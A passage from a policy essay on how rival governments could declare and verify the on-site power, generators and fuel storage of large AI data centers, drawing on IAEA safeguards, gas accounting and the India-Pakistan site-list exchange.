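In a disclosure, "generators on site" has to include rented machines, or the owner of a site like Colossus 2 could leave out everything that was running. It should exclude machines that exist only in a permit, or Hubbard would appear to be seven times its actual size. Fuel storage capacity is a better entry than the current amount of fuel because inspectors can measure a tank once, while its contents change every day.

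A missed grid-connection date would be poor evidence of bad faith, since utilities often move these dates by years. An owner could attach the utility's latest letter. Much of the other information already exists. Occam Edge notes that Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, asks data centers whether they can run disconnected from the grid and how long their batteries and backup generators could carry the load.

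Fuel storage would be the hardest item to verify from outside, because a rival could easily miss a salt cavern or diesel spread among the backup generators. A site visit would help inspectors check the diesel, but they would also need drilling records or gas accounts to check a cavern.

### Measuring power and gas

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among the methods a state could use to catch cheating with little or no access to the other side's facilities. On-site power weakens that method, because no utility records what an off-grid site consumes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses monitoring devices attached to the chips themselves, but warns that many of the technologies it describes have yet to be built or tested under pressure.

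A detailed power reading might show what kind of work the chips are doing. Chips training one model raise and lower their power use together, while the power used to serve customers tends to follow the time of day. The owner could blur the difference with the same filler calculations and batteries that protect its generators. A detailed reading would also expose trade secrets, such as when a training run began and how often it failed.

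Daily totals would be enough for the declaration, because endurance doesn't depend on what the chips are computing. Meters on the generators and the grid connection would measure the load.

Comparing the gas that enters a site with the electricity it generates would also make it hard to fill a secret store from the pipeline. Suppose inspectors could account for a 1 GW site's gas only to within 5 percent. An owner hiding within that margin could divert 0.01 of the 0.2 billion cubic feet (Bcf) that the site burns each day:

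- A 90-day store holds 18 Bcf and would take 1,800 days to fill, or about five years.
- A seven-day store holds 1.4 Bcf and would take 140 days.

The method would miss fuel that arrived by truck, but satellites or roadside cameras might well detect the thousands of truckloads needed for a 90-day store.

### What civilian reactors already report

Nuclear-armed states already declare some civilian reactors to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to accept these inspections, but each has volunteered some of its facilities. The American agreement took effect in 1980 and the Chinese one in 1989. The IAEA chooses which of the offered sites to inspect, and it chooses very few.

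The operator of an inspected reactor reports the reactor's design and keeps accounts of the fuel that enters and leaves the core. IAEA inspectors therefore learn when the reactor refuels, though the agency keeps the details confidential. They don't learn whether the reactor could power a data center during a blackout, because safeguards aren't designed to check this.

The United States also excludes activities with direct national security significance. A similar exclusion in a data center agreement could exempt the sites a rival cares about most, such as the one planned at Savannah River.

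The refueling line would add little to what is already public about American reactors. The NRC posts the power level of every commercial reactor each day, so anyone can see when one has stopped. China publishes figures less often, mostly electricity output by plant or unit. The IAEA's public database covers yearly output and outages in both countries.

### Targets, business secrets and lies

The most obvious objection to declarations is that they would help an attacker choose targets. Permits already show so much that declarations would reveal few new locations, but they would reveal how long a blackout would have to last to stop a site. That information would reassure a rival, but criminals and terrorists could also use it, which is a good reason not to publish it.

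Owners could reduce the danger by declaring how much fuel they store as a range. A rival worried about a 90-day training run needs to know whether a site stores less than two days of fuel, two to seven days, or more, but the exact number of gallons wouldn't change its judgment.

Companies would object that competitors could learn when their new computing capacity will come online. Floodlight reports that many developers already require local governments and residents to sign nondisclosure agreements. Reporters and investors uncover much of this anyway, but usually late and in pieces. A company may value even a few months of secrecy. Occam Edge, which wants much more disclosure for investors, accepts that security or competition can justify keeping some technical material private.

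Owners and governments could also lie. In the earlier invented example, 2 percent of large AI sites were wartime sites, and half of those had a 90-day fuel store. If every wartime owner with such a store denied it, a site's declaration that it had none would leave the 2 percent almost unchanged. If inspectors would find four out of five hidden stores, a site that declared no store and passed inspection would have about a 1.2 percent chance of being a wartime site. That is a small change for a site that hardly anyone suspected, but if the rival had first put the chance at 50 percent, the same inspection would lower its estimate to about 38 percent.

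Declarations would therefore be most useful for a few suspicious sites, and only if inspections or some other independent check could verify them. They would also make deception riskier, because a rival that discovered a fuel store would see fewer innocent explanations for it if the owner had signed a statement that there was no store.

### A private exchange between governments

India and Pakistan show that rivals can exchange lists of sensitive sites without publishing them. In a 1988 agreement, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites and their locations. They continued after the fighting of 1999 and 2025. Neither side inspects the other's sites, so the lists could be incomplete. An exchange about data centers could include a similar promise, which would partly answer the objection about targets.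 However, a state planning a preventive attack would be unlikely to honor it.

In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Neither government seems to have published detailed rules for the channel. An emergency channel is poorly suited to routine paperwork. Chinese officials have also sometimes refused to answer in a crisis. In February 2023, for example, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

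The dialogue would be a better place to agree on the form, and the channel could then carry updates, such as a notice that a site had doubled its fuel storage. Washington and Moscow have separate offices for this kind of work, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988 and pass along routine notices about missile launches and arms-control treaties.

Each government might start with its five or ten largest sites. China would learn details about stored fuel that aren't in American permits, and the United States would get an official account of Chinese sites, which have a thinner public record. Washington would first have to collect the figures from private companies under some authority other than EIA's statistical surveys. No federal agency seems to have a complete set for off-grid sites.
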